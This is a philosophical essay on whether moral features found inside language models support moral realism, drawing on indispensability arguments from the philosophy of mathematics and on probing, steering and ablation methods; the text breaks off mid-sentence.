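# Indispensability arguments for moral facts and the moral features that networks use to predict people

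## Moral facts, moral attitudes and networks that predict people

An indispensability argument is an argument that we should believe in something because we cannot do without it. The best-known example comes from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, who held that we should believe in numbers because science requires them. Some philosophers argue similarly in ethics that if our best account of the world, or some activity we cannot give up, requires moral truths, then we have grounds to believe in them. Other philosophers think people's moral opinions are all we need.

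Neural networks have brought a new kind of evidence into this dispute. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, learn to predict text, much of which concerns what people approve of, resent, forbid and forgive. Researchers have reported patterns of activity inside these networks that vary with the moral character of what the text describes. If a network cannot predict people well without such patterns, that might be a sign that there are moral truths, or only that people have moral opinions.

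Suppose a network receives a short passage in which a woman turns a corner and sees some boys torturing a dog, and it has to predict what she says and does next. This example adapts one that the philosopher Gilbert Harman used in 1977, in which boys set fire to a cat. A good predictor will give high odds to her shouting at them or running over, and low odds to her asking them for the time. So something inside the network has to distinguish this scene from one in which the boys are washing the dog. Now suppose researchers find a pattern that is strong for torture, theft and betrayal and weak for dog-washing, and that removing it makes predictions about the woman worse. The researchers could label the pattern "this is wrong" or "she will think this is wrong". They cannot choose between the labels from this scene alone, because both fit it.

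### Where facts and attitudes come apart

A moral attitude is a person's or group's belief, feeling or norm about what is right or wrong. The woman's horror is a moral attitude, and so is a town's unwritten rule against hurting animals. A moral fact is what makes a moral claim true, on the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of independence with a diamond, which would still be carbon if we all believed otherwise, but is worth $1,000 only because of what people think. Moral facts, if there are any, don't depend on what people think, just as the diamond's being carbon doesn't.

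Moral facts are easy to confuse with facts about people's moral attitudes. It is a fact that the woman disapproves of the torture, and a psychologist could establish it by asking her. But it is a fact about her, and it would hold whether or not the torture was wrong.

The difference between moral facts and moral attitudes is plainest when many people approve of something terrible. Most white Southerners in the United States before the Civil War approved of slavery. To predict what such a person would say at a slave auction, one needs to know that he approves of slavery. If there are moral facts, the auction was wrong despite his approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses this example to explain that people on the realist side want to make sense of the thought that what is wrong with slavery goes beyond taste, preference or common social practice.

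Language models trained only on old text now give us a working version of this case. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained from scratch on writing from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office, a hostile stereotype of the time. A larger model, given a neutral news opener, produced a birth notice. From one sample of each kind and a screen over neutral prompts, we learn that the prejudice can be elicited, but not much about how often it appears. The researchers rightly count the column as evidence that the model learned what it was supposed to learn, since producing such text is part of predicting Polish newspapers of the period well, but it is not evidence about who is fit for communal office.

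The Classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) asks participants to predict how a model trained only on pre-1930 English text will judge a situation (good, bad or neither) and what reason it will give. The researchers chose twelve questions without moral vocabulary from about 420 candidate wordings. They score each prediction against an answer collected from the model beforehand, so participants can earn points by predicting a verdict they find appalling.

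These attitudes may not be those of the whole society. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models can write like someone from a given past setting, warns that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them, and that the written record is a biased sample of what people did. This bias matters a lot for slavery, because slaveholders left far more print than the people they enslaved, who did not share their approval, so "the society approved" usually means that the people who did the writing approved.

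### How a language model predicts, and how researchers look inside

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Engineers run text through it, and at each point the model produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the text runs "She shouted that what they were doing was" and the writer's next word was "wrong". If the model gave "wrong" the probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 at 0.5. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Makers of chat assistants then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of answers.

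The model learns whatever lowers the penalty, so nobody has to teach it grammar, geography or ethics as subjects. The penalty depends only on what the writer wrote next. If a slaveholder's next word was "lawful", training pushes the model towards "lawful".

The model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called a hidden state, often thousands of numbers long in a large model. The layer updates each token's hidden state using those of earlier tokens. We can picture a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of axes. The last layer's hidden state at the final word of the passage about the boys determines the model's probabilities for the next word, so anything in the passage that affects the prediction must affect that hidden state. Engineers don't choose what the individual numbers mean, so researchers have to work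 it out afterwards.

A feature is a pattern in hidden states that varies with some property of the text. In the simplest case it is a direction in the space of hidden states, which we can write as a unit vector *v*. The feature's strength in a hidden state *h* is the dot product *h·v*, which we get by multiplying the matching entries of *h* and *v* and adding up the results. A moral feature is a feature that varies with the moral character of the text. It might stand for wrongness, for what most people call wrong, or just for the presence of words like "victim".

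Researchers read out a feature with a probe, a small separate classifier. They might collect the model's hidden states for a thousand sentences about kind and cruel acts, have people label each sentence, and train the probe to predict the labels from the hidden states. They then test it on new sentences. If it predicts those labels well, the hidden states carry information that matches the labels. Because the labels came from people, the probe has found something that matches those people's moral attitudes, though it may match other things too. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

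Steering is a way to test whether a model uses a direction. While the model is running, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and observe the effect on the output. If adding the supposed "wrong" direction makes the model predict that the woman will shout at boys who are only washing the dog, then the direction has some influence on what the model predicts about her.

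In ablation, researchers instead remove the direction, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v* so that the hidden state has no component along *v*, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Since any damage to the network might hurt its predictions, they can also remove random directions for comparison. If removing the moral direction worsens predictions about the woman far more than removing a random one does, then the network was relying on the moral direction. Of the methods here, ablation comes closest to testing whether the predictions require the direction, which is why it matters for an argument about indispensability.

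### What the woman does when she says "That's wrong"

If the network predicts that the woman will say "That's wrong", it has predicted a moral sentence, and philosophers disagree about what such a sentence does. Someone can hold any of the positions below and still accept that she is horrified and will probably shout. The positions differ over what, if anything, makes her sentence correct or incorrect apart from attitudes like hers.

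Moral realists take the sentence at face value, as reporting a fact in the way "The cat is black" does, and they hold that some reports of this kind are true. Naturalist realists add that moral facts are natural facts, which can be studied like those of the sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) also describes moral facts on this view as stance-independent, meaning that they do not depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. A simple example of naturalism is the view that goodness is pleasure. A naturalist need not claim that the two words mean the same thing. "Water" does not mean "H₂O", and people had to discover that water is H₂O; perhaps wrongness is some natural property in the same way. Naturalists disagree about what makes a fact natural. The usual answer is that natural facts are the ones we learn about through scientific methods, but this leaves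 much open to dispute.

Robust realists also think that the woman reports a fact, but one that the sciences could not find. The label comes from the philosopher David Enoch, whose *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007) defends "non-natural, irreducibly normative truths" that we discover, when our inquiries go well, rather than create. Normative truths concern what we ought to do or have reason to do, so they include more than moral truths. His later book, *Taking Morality Seriously*, applies the view to ethics, holding that moral truths are objective and do not reduce to natural truths.

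Expressivists think that the woman is voicing an attitude, not reporting a fact. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this kind of view, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, the modern version holds that moral claims express states such as desires, emotions and commitments, and get their meaning from those states. Expressing a state is different from describing it. "I disapprove of this" describes the woman's state of mind, and would be false if she were secretly enjoying herself. On the expressivist account, "This is wrong" expresses her disapproval without describing it.

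Error theorists agree with realists that the woman means to report a moral fact. But they hold that there are no such facts, so her sentence, however heartfelt, is not true. The usual comparison is with an atheist, who thinks that people who say "God loves you" mean it as a truth but that nothing in the world makes it true.

Some philosophers think moral truths exist but depend on us, as the diamond's price does. Such truths are not moral facts in the sense given above, which would hold regardless of what anyone thought.

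### Supervenience

Philosophers from all these camps also discuss supervenience, the idea that there can be no moral difference between two cases without some non-moral difference. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* is a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched his in every non-moral respect, including how much he took, how he took it, his customers' trust in him, what he did with the money and everything that followed. Likewise, in the dog example, if a vet causes a dog just as much pain and does nothing wrong, something non-moral must differ, such as her purpose or the lack of an anaesthetic.

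The idea has stronger and weaker forms. In the weak form, the pattern holds within any one possible world, so the right acts could be the ones that maximize happiness in one world and the ones that obey Kant's moral law in another. The strong form rules this out by requiring that, necessarily, anything with a moral property F also has some non-moral property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. Neither form holds in reverse, since two acts can both be wrong and still differ in many non-moral ways.

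Supervenience describes a pattern without explaining it, and non-realists can accept it too. R. M. Hare, who thought the word "good" was mainly used to commend, treated supervenience as a demand for consistency. He thought it was irrational to commend one thing for its non-moral properties and refuse to commend another with exactly the same properties.

Supervenience makes moral features harder to interpret. If its strong form is true, whatever varies exactly with wrongness also varies exactly with some combination of non-moral properties, though that combination may be far too long to write down. So a direction in a network that was strong for every wrong act, and for nothing else, could represent either wrongness or that combination, and a naturalist realist may reply that these are the same property. Attitudes are different because they depend on the observer. If a story describes a slave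 auction from a planter's point of view and then from an abolitionist's, the attitudes change completely, while the auction and whatever moral character it has stay the same.

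## The indispensability argument in science and mathematics

Most philosophers think that numbers, if they exist, have no location and cause nothing, so no instrument will ever detect one. Platonists believe that numbers exist anyway, while nominalists deny it. Quine and Putnam argued that we should believe in numbers because science can't do without them, which is a reason a scientist could take seriously. Enoch models his argument for irreducibly normative truths on theirs, and these truths are just as hard to detect as numbers.

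The philosopher Mark Colyvan gives the usual version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We should believe in all the things that our best scientific theories can't do without, and in nothing else.
2. Our best scientific theories can't do without numbers and other mathematical objects.
3. So we should believe in numbers and other mathematical objects.

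The conclusion follows from the premises, so a nominalist has to reject one of them. The argument is hardest to resist for people who believe in electrons and black holes. They have never seen an electron, but believe in electrons because successful theories require them. Quine thought it was a double standard for such people to refuse to believe in numbers.

Neither Quine nor Putnam wrote the argument down in quite this form. Paseau and Baker point out in *Indispensability* that Quine gave only loose versions and that Putnam came closer in 1971, when he wrote of "the intellectual dishonesty of denying the existence of what one daily presupposes". Putnam later backed away from the conclusion and even suggested that he had never endorsed it.

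### How Quine worked out what a theory commits us to

Physicists mention many things that they don't believe in, so we need a way to tell which mentions commit them to a thing's existence. Quine held that a theory commits us to whatever it quantifies over, which he summarized as "To be is to be a value of a variable". A theory quantifies over cities if it includes a claim such as "There is a city larger than Hobart", and over numbers if it includes "There is a number larger than 100". Both sentences have the same form, and Quine saw no reason to take only one at face value.

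To apply the test, we choose our best theory and rewrite it in first-order logic, a formal language in which every general claim begins with "for every thing" or "there is a thing". We then ask what has to exist for the rewritten claims to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indispensability Argument in the Philosophy of Mathematics* works through Coulomb's law, which gives the force *F* between two particles with charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ at a distance *r*:

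*F* = *k* |*q*₁*q*₂| / *r*²

Coulomb's law can be rewritten to begin "for every two charged particles, there is a function". The function takes numbers (the two charges, the distance and the constant *k*) to another number, the force. So anyone who accepts the law as it stands accepts that functions and numbers exist, as well as particles. Physicists use the law to study particles and have no interest in proving that functions exist, but on Quine's view accepting the law still commits them to functions.

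We can sometimes avoid a commitment by rephrasing. In 1947, when Quine still hoped to do without numbers, he and the philosopher Nelson Goodman tried this for arithmetic. For example, we can replace 2 + 3 = 5 with the claim that if a bowl contains exactly two apples and exactly three pears, and nothing is both, then it contains exactly five things that are apples or pears. We don't need the number two to say that the bowl contains exactly two apples, since this means that it contains an apple and another apple, and that any apple in it is one of those. But Quine couldn't extend the method to the more advanced mathematics that physicists use, and he reluctantly became a platonist.

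Paseau and Baker argue that a convenient assumption in one branch of science doesn't settle what we should accept once we have taken all of science into account. For example, linguists find it convenient to treat "Mother Teresa was a good person" as either true or false, but that alone doesn't show that we should accept truths about goodness.

### Naturalism and holism

Premise 1 has two halves, "all" and "nothing else". Quine supported the "nothing else" half with naturalism, which for him meant that we find out what exists by doing science, and that philosophers have no higher standpoint from which to add to or overrule its results. Naturalism rules out believing in reincarnation on mystical grounds, but a naturalist would have to accept reincarnation if our best scientific theories came to require it.

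Few philosophers now accept the strictest naturalism, on which we should believe a claim if, and only if, science endorses it. Paseau and Baker explain that we may have good evidence on questions that science leaves open, and they give what right action consists in as a possible example. A strict naturalist would accept moral facts only if a scientific theory needed them, as physics needs electrons. But the indispensability argument for numbers doesn't need the "only if" half of strict naturalism. It works just as well if we should believe in everything our best theories can't do without, whatever else we believe in.

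For the "all" half, Quine relied on confirmational holism, the view that evidence supports or undermines whole theories and not single claims. In the 1840s, for example, astronomers worried that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. To predict that path, they had to combine Newton's law of gravity with calculus, a list of the known planets, estimates of their masses and assumptions about telescopes, and the mistake could have been in any of these. They guessed that the list was one planet short, and then found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist and the error was in Newton's law.

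If evidence works like this, a successful prediction supports everything used to make it. The discovery of Neptune was evidence for the law of gravity and also for calculus, which astronomers needed to work out where to look.

### What it takes to dispense with something

If we could dispense with a thing whenever another theory had the same observable consequences without mentioning it, we could dispense with electrons and everything else we can't observe. This follows from a theorem that the logician William Craig proved in 1953.

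We first sort a theory's vocabulary into observational words, such as "flash" and "track", and theoretical words, such as "electron". If a machine can check what counts as an axiom of the theory, it can also list the theory's consequences and pick out those that use only observational words. Call these *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, and so on. This list may not work as a set of axioms, because a machine could search it forever without establishing that a given sentence is not on it. Craig's solution was to take as the *n*th axiom the sentence *sₙ* repeated *n* times, joined by "and". To check a candidate, the machine counts the repetitions, runs the list up to that point and compares. Each axiom is equivalent to the sentence it repeats, so the new theory has exactly the same observational consequences as the old one but uses no theoretical words.

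No physicist would want this theory, because it has infinitely many unconnected axioms and we can only write it down by starting from the theory with electrons.

In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel called the resulting puzzle "the theoretician's dilemma". Theoretical words are useless if they don't help us connect one observation with another, and unnecessary if they do, because a theory like Craig's connects the same observations without them. Hempel rejected this conclusion, arguing that we want a theory to do more than let us deduce observations from one another.

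Hempel gives the example of a theory in which "white phosphorus" is a theoretical term, and any lump of white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30 °C. No purely observational claim follows logically from this theory, because it doesn't say which lumps, if any, are white phosphorus. The replacement we get by Craig's method is therefore empty. But a chemist with a lump that smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine has good reason to think it is white phosphorus, and so to expect it to catch fire at about 30 °C. Dropping the theoretical term would preserve every observational claim we could deduce from the theory, but we would lose this prediction.

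Colyvan therefore counts a thing as dispensable only if the theory that remains without it is attractive, and perhaps more attractive than the original. He judges this by the usual standards for scientific theories, such as fit with the evidence, simplicity, explanatory power, unification of different phenomena, and fertility, meaning how well a theory leads to further discoveries. Scientists and philosophers disagree about how much weight each standard should get, so whether something is dispensable can be a matter of judgement. If some enormous, unwieldy network could predict people without the moral features another network uses, that would tell us little about whether those features are dispensable in Colyvan's sense.

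### Field's physics without numbers

The philosopher Hartry Field accepted this challenge in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). He thought the usefulness of mathematics in science was the only serious reason to believe in numbers, so he tried to show that science could have decent theories without them.

Field modeled his approach on David Hilbert's work on geometry. Hilbert had described space without coordinates or lengths, using claims such as "this point lies between those two" and "this segment matches that one". Field did something similar for Newton's theory of gravity, using relations among regions of space-time instead of giving a body's mass as a number of kilograms. His approach replaces the "2" in "The sphere has a mass of 2 kg" with a comparison between two regions, one twice as long as the other.

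Field also had to explain why mathematics works so well if there are no numbers. He argued that mathematics is conservative, which means, roughly, that adding it to a theory that doesn't mention numbers doesn't let us derive any new number-free conclusions. Suppose we know that a bowl contains exactly two apples, exactly three pears and nothing else. We can use 2 + 3 = 5 to conclude that it contains exactly five pieces of fruit, but we could reach the same conclusion by logic alone, with more effort. If all mathematics is like this, scientists can safely use it as a shortcut even if it isn't true.

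Few philosophers think that Field succeeded. To replace numbers, he needs either a contested theory of parts and wholes or second-order logic, which lets us generalize about properties as well as things, and which Quine dismissed as "set theory in sheep's clothing". Field also applied his method to only part of Newtonian physics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Colyvan reports David Malament's argument that the method probably won't work for quantum mechanics, because physicists formulate it with spaces of infinitely many dimensions. Mark Balaguer has since suggested a way around this problem, which Otávio Bueno has criticized.

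Still, Field showed that something can be useful without being true, and that we can sometimes explain why it is useful. Many nominalists no longer dispute premise 2 and instead argue that we may need mathematics without having any reason to believe that numbers exist.

### Idealizations and atoms

Physicists who study waves in deep water often assume that the ocean is infinitely deep. They also treat fluids as continuous, though they know fluids consist of molecules. Penelope Maddy used these cases in the 1990s to argue that scientists don't believe everything in their best theories. They use whatever mathematics works, without concluding that the ocean is infinitely deep. This practice seems to conflict with holism, the view that a theory's success supports all its parts equally. Since a naturalist is supposed to respect what scientists do, Maddy kept naturalism and gave up holism.

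Atoms are a harder case for Quine because they turned out to exist. Nineteenth-century chemists used them to explain, among other things, why elements combine in fixed proportions, and by 1900 atoms were part of the best available theory. Yet some prominent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, still did not believe in them. They changed their minds after Jean Perrin studied the motion of tiny grains in liquid, from 1908 onwards. Perrin used this motion to calculate how many molecules there are in a given amount of a substance, and his result agreed with those from quite different methods.

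According to premise 1, the doubters should have believed in atoms before Perrin's experiments, since chemistry needed atoms as much then as afterwards. But scientists seem to have also wanted evidence that bore on atoms in particular. If so, numbers are now in the same position as atoms in 1900, and no experiment like Perrin's will change that, because numbers don't cause anything.

According to Anderson's *Indispensability and Naturalism* (2001), Colyvan replied that Maddy was working with an unsatisfactory conception of naturalism. A naturalist in Quine's sense can criticize scientists as long as the criticism is scientific in spirit, and Ostwald may just have been too cautious. The ocean example can also be answered. The assumption of infinite depth is not indispensable, because oceanographers can write more accurate equations for water with a floor. It only makes the calculations easier.

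I find the answer about the ocean convincing, but the one about atoms comes at a price.

 

Much of the appeal of premise 1 came from the idea that philosophers should defer to scientists about what exists. If a philosopher may overrule Ostwald about atoms, it is harder to argue that a nominalist may not overrule physicists about numbers.

Set theorists have long asked how many real numbers there are, and the standard axioms don't settle the question. Maddy observed that they argue for and against new axioms on mathematical grounds, without checking the latest physics. If mathematics got its support from science, they should be checking. Quine partly accepted this consequence and called the parts of set theory with no use in science "mathematical recreation". Most mathematicians would be surprised to learn that these parts have a weaker claim to truth because physicists haven't found a use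 for them.

### What every rival theory shares

In 1993 Elliott Sober gave a different argument against holism, that evidence supports a hypothesis only in comparison with a rival. An observation *O* favours hypothesis *H*₁ over hypothesis *H*₂ if P(*O* | *H*₁) > P(*O* | *H*₂). Seeing a planet where the calculations had put Neptune is very probable if there is an eighth planet there and very improbable if there isn't, so the sighting strongly favours the hypothesis that there is one. But astronomers on both sides of that question used the same calculus, so the sighting couldn't favour calculus over a rival.

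Sober added that scientists use mathematics as much in their failed predictions as in their successful ones. The astronomers who predicted Vulcan used the same calculus as those who predicted Neptune, and nobody took Vulcan's absence as evidence against calculus. If failed predictions don't count against mathematics, it is hard to see why successful ones should count in its favor.

Colyvan replies that Sober's test is too narrow. One could hypothesise that there are no electrons, but that everything we can observe happens as if there were. This hypothesis makes every observation exactly as probable as the ordinary theory does, so by Sober's test no observation could favour electrons over it. Physicists still reject it because it is contrived and explains nothing. They must therefore be using standards such as simplicity and explanatory power, and a theory with numbers may do better by those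 standards than a number-free one like Field's.

This reply preserves a reason to believe in numbers, but not quite Quine's, which was that the evidence for physics is also evidence for numbers. On Colyvan's reply, we should believe in numbers because theories that include them are better in other respects. Sober acknowledged that his objection does not refute premise 1. But someone who accepts the objection and keeps the conclusion has to believe in things that observation doesn't support. Marcus, in *The holistic presumptions of the indispensability argument*, argues that versions of the argument without holism are incomplete, because they need another premise to extend the evidence to mathematics.

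### Numbers as labels for physical facts

A ladder that is three metres long is also about 9.84 feet long. The number changes with the unit but the ladder stays the same, so the number may seem to be only a label for the ladder's length. Joseph Melia bases his objection on this idea, holding that scientists use numbers to index physical quantities, much as we use map references to pick out places.

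We may be unable to avoid using numbers to label distances. Without them we would need a separate phrase for each of the infinitely many possible distances between two things. Using numbers, we need only the phrase "is … metres from" and numbers to fill the gap. Melia (2000), in *Weaseling away the indispensability argument*, considers replacing a theory with all its number-free consequences, much as Craig's method would. He rejects this because numbers let us say things about the physical world that we may be unable to say without them. He therefore grants that numbers are indispensable, but denies that this is a reason to believe in them.

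Melia says scientists can take back the parts of a statement they don't mean. A speaker might report that everybody on the team got a bonus, and then add "except Tom, who had already left". We don't accuse her of contradicting herself, because she has used a simple sentence to get most of her message across and then corrected it. In the same way, a physicist could state Coulomb's law and add that there are no numbers. Melia calls this weaseling and thinks it is rational.

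Yvonne Raley objected with a dilemma. If Melia can tell us what the physicist means without mentioning numbers, he is just trying to rewrite science as Field did. If he can't, we might as well conclude that the physicist has contradicted herself. Knowles and Liggins, in *Good weasel hunting*, answer that Raley has missed the point. Melia's claim is that we can state some physical facts only by weaseling, so it is no objection that he can't state them in another way. They admit that Melia never explains how a sentence about numbers can convey something purely physical. They suggest that it might work like "The fridge is empty", which people use to mean that there is no food in the fridge, although it is full of air.

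This answer makes Melia's position consistent, but it doesn't show that scientists are in fact weaseling. Melia thinks they are because, he says, almost all of them deny that there are mathematical objects. Perhaps many have never thought about it. Another worry is that his method could be used on anything. A sceptic about electrons could state all of modern physics and then take back the claim that electrons exist. Melia needs to explain why we may do this with numbers but not with electrons, and the obvious explanation is that electrons cause things to happen while numbers only help us describe them.

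### Cicadas and prime numbers

Melia and Colyvan came to agree on what a platonist would have to show. In *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, the philosopher Alan Baker recalls that both of them thought it wasn't enough for mathematics to be indispensable. It also had to play a part in explaining things, as electrons do. Baker therefore defends a narrower argument:

1. We should believe in anything that plays an indispensable part in our best scientific explanations.
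2. Mathematical objects play such a part.
3. So we should believe in mathematical objects.

This is close to ordinary inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a claim because it would best explain what we observe. It also avoids Maddy's examples, since nobody uses the ocean's infinite depth to explain anything. But premise 2 is now harder to establish, because numbers may appear in an explanation only as labels.

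Baker's best-known example, from 2005, concerns North American cicadas. The young insects live underground for years, and then a whole brood comes out at once, every 13 years in some species and every 17 in others. Both numbers are prime, and some biologists have suggested that this is because a prime cycle helps the insects avoid predators or avoid breeding with other broods.

Suppose a predator becomes common every few years. If the cicadas emerge every *n* years and the predator peaks every *p* years, they coincide every lcm(*n*, *p*) years, where the least common multiple (lcm) is the smallest number that both *n* and *p* divide. If *n* and *p* share no factor except 1, this is *n* × *p*, and otherwise it is smaller. A prime number shares no factor except 1 with any smaller number. Baker supposes that ecological conditions limit the cicadas in some region to cycles of 14 to 18 years.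 The table gives the years between meetings for each cycle.

| Cicada cycle (years) | Predator every 2 years | Every 3 | Every 4 | Every 5 | Every 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 70 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 85 | 102 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 18 |

A 17-year cycle does best against every predator except the five-year one, against which an 18-year cycle does slightly better, though both kinds of cicada meet that predator at one emergence in five. If fewer meetings mean more surviving offspring, natural selection should favour the 17-year cycle. Baker argues that this explanation includes a fact about prime numbers as well as facts about insects, and that leaving out the fact about primes would make the explanation worse.

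Some critics doubt the biology, since it isn't clear that the cicadas ever faced predators with regular cycles. Others ask why we should count in years, since seventeen years is 68 seasons and 68 isn't prime. Baker's defenders can reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because cicadas emerge at a particular time of year.

A nominalist can also give the explanation in terms of time and leave numbers out. If we lay rods as long as one predator cycle end to end, beside a row of rods as long as one cicada cycle, how often the ends line up depends on the lengths, whatever we call them. On this view, "17 is prime" is a quick way to pick out the right length of time. Chris Daly and Simon Langford take a similar position in *Mathematical explanation and indispensability arguments* (2009), defending Melia's view that mathematics indexes quantities. They argue that even if we can't state the explanation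 without mathematics, the mathematics doesn't explain anything.

The platonist's best answer is that the number-theoretic explanation is far more general. Rods explain why one length of time works against particular predators, while the theorem about primes explains why any prime cycle would work against any shorter one, in cicadas or anything else. *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* tests this answer against a counterfactual theory of explanation, on which we explain something by showing how it would have been different if other things had been different. It concludes that considerations of generality favor the nominalist.

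Baker has admitted that he doesn't know how to show that the mathematics is explanatory, and that the two sides seem to have reached an impasse. He thinks the nominalist has the burden of proof, because biologists write about the cicadas as if the mathematics explained something. Knowles and Liggins reply that biologists are good judges of whether an explanation is good, but show no sign of having an opinion on whether the primes themselves are explanatory or only stand in for lengths of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if the indispensability argument is the only good argument for platonism and it fails, nominalism may have no better support.

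## The argument restated for networks that predict people

Quine's argument starts from our best scientific theories. A network that predicts people isn't a theory in the ordinary sense, but we can put it in the theory's place:

1. We should believe in whatever the best predictors cannot do without.
2. The best predictors of what people say and do cannot do without moral features.
3. So there are moral facts.

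The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises here, as it does in the argument for numbers. The premises only give us a reason to believe in moral features, which are patterns of numbers in a computer, and even an error theorist can believe in those. To conclude that there are moral facts, we have to add the premise that the features stand for moral facts.

A witch trial shows why this addition needs its own argument. Suppose a network has to predict the court records of a seventeenth-century witch trial. It will do badly unless it has a feature that separates the people the villagers take for witches from everyone else, and its predictions will get worse if researchers remove that feature. We would conclude that the villagers believed in witches, not that witches existed. A realist has to show that wrongness differs from witchcraft in this respect.

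### Four grades of need

"Cannot do without" can mean at least four things. Let *L*(*f*) be network *f*'s average penalty per token on a set of passages about people. Let *f*₋ₘ be the same network after researchers ablate the moral feature *m*, and let *g*₋ₘ be the best network of the same size that they can train without access to *m*. Let ε be the smallest rise in the penalty that we choose to count.

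| Grade | Condition | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can predict the moral labels of new sentences from the hidden states | Probing |
| Used | Changing the feature changes what the network predicts | Steering, or copying the feature's strength from one passage into another |
| Needed | *L*(*f*₋ₘ) − *L*(*f*) > ε | Ablation |
| Irreplaceable | *L*(*g*₋ₘ) − *L*(*f*) > ε | Retraining from scratch without access to the feature |

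Suppose the penalty is 2.00 for the intact network, 2.30 after ablation and 2.01 for the retrained network. A rise of 0.30 means that the network typically gives the writer's actual next word about a quarter less probability. If we set ε at 0.05, the feature is needed. But it isn't irreplaceable, because a network that never had it learned to predict almost as well in some other way.

A feature can be decodable without being used. In an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), tree rings carry information about a tree's age, though nothing in the tree uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech from a language model's hidden states and measured how its predictions changed. A probe's accuracy at reading a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on that property. *Improving Causal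 Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two checks on such experiments. The predictions should worsen more than they do when researchers delete the same amount of random information, and they should recover when researchers put the deleted information back.

Ablation can still make a feature look more important than it is. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an uninformative value. A classifier trained on intact photographs then got 0.5% of them right. A new classifier trained on the damaged photographs got 63.53% right, compared with 76.68% for a classifier trained and tested on intact ones. So the remaining pixels could largely substitute for the missing ones, and the old classifier failed largely because it hadn't been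 trained on such pictures. An ablated language model may fail for the same reason, since its later layers receive hidden states unlike any they received in training.

Ablation can also underestimate what a component does, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, a part of the network that brings in information from earlier words, another attention layer had a larger effect and compensated for the loss. The second layer may carry the same moral information as the first. This matters for premise 2, which is about whether a network can do without that information, wherever it is stored.

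Irreplaceability is the hardest grade to test. If a feature is an input, such as age in a table of medical records, researchers can delete the column and train again. But a network builds its moral features out of ordinary words. If researchers delete one direction throughout training, the network can put the same information in another direction. If they cut every passage of moral talk from the training text, they change the data as well as the feature. They could penalize the network whenever a probe can read moral labels from its hidden states, but this only keeps out what that probe can read, and it might also destroy information about pain or fear. Starting from a network whose feature has already been erased isn't safe either, because an erased concept can come back during further training, even on unrelated material, according to *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial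 Interpretability* (2026).

Premise 2 is about all the best networks, but even a clean retraining experiment would cover only a few. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that models can predict about equally well while relying on different variables. They measure a model's reliance on a variable by scrambling the variable and dividing the new loss by the old one, so a reliance of 2 means the loss doubles. They then look for the lowest reliance among all the models whose loss is within a fixed margin of a good reference model's. If that minimum is high, every good model has to use the variable. A defender of premise 2 needs to show this for moral features, but Fisher and colleagues describe calculating the minimum for neural networks as an open problem.

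### Best for its size or best of all

The features a predictor needs also depend on its data and its size. A network trained on railway timetables does not need moral features, however large it is.

To state the dependence on size, we can use a definition from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They take a family *V* of predictors, which could be all the networks of a certain size, and define *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) as the lowest average penalty that any of them can reach when predicting *Y* from *X*. Let *X* be a passage, *Y* what comes next, and *m*(*X*) the strength of the moral feature. The value of the feature to the family is then

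*N*ᵥ(*m*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *m*(*X*))

This is how much the penalty falls when we give the predictors the feature. It is zero if the family includes every possible predictor, because the feature's strength depends only on the passage and an unlimited predictor could work it out from that. It can be large for a limited family. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the enemy's plans, and a reader with unlimited computing power could recover them, but for anyone else decryption makes the information usable without adding any.

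This result is about features, but supervenience gives a similar one for moral facts. A passage may leave out something that matters morally, such as whether the vet gave the dog an anaesthetic. So suppose the predictor knows all the non-moral facts *N* of a case. If supervenience holds, these settle the moral facts *M*, and so

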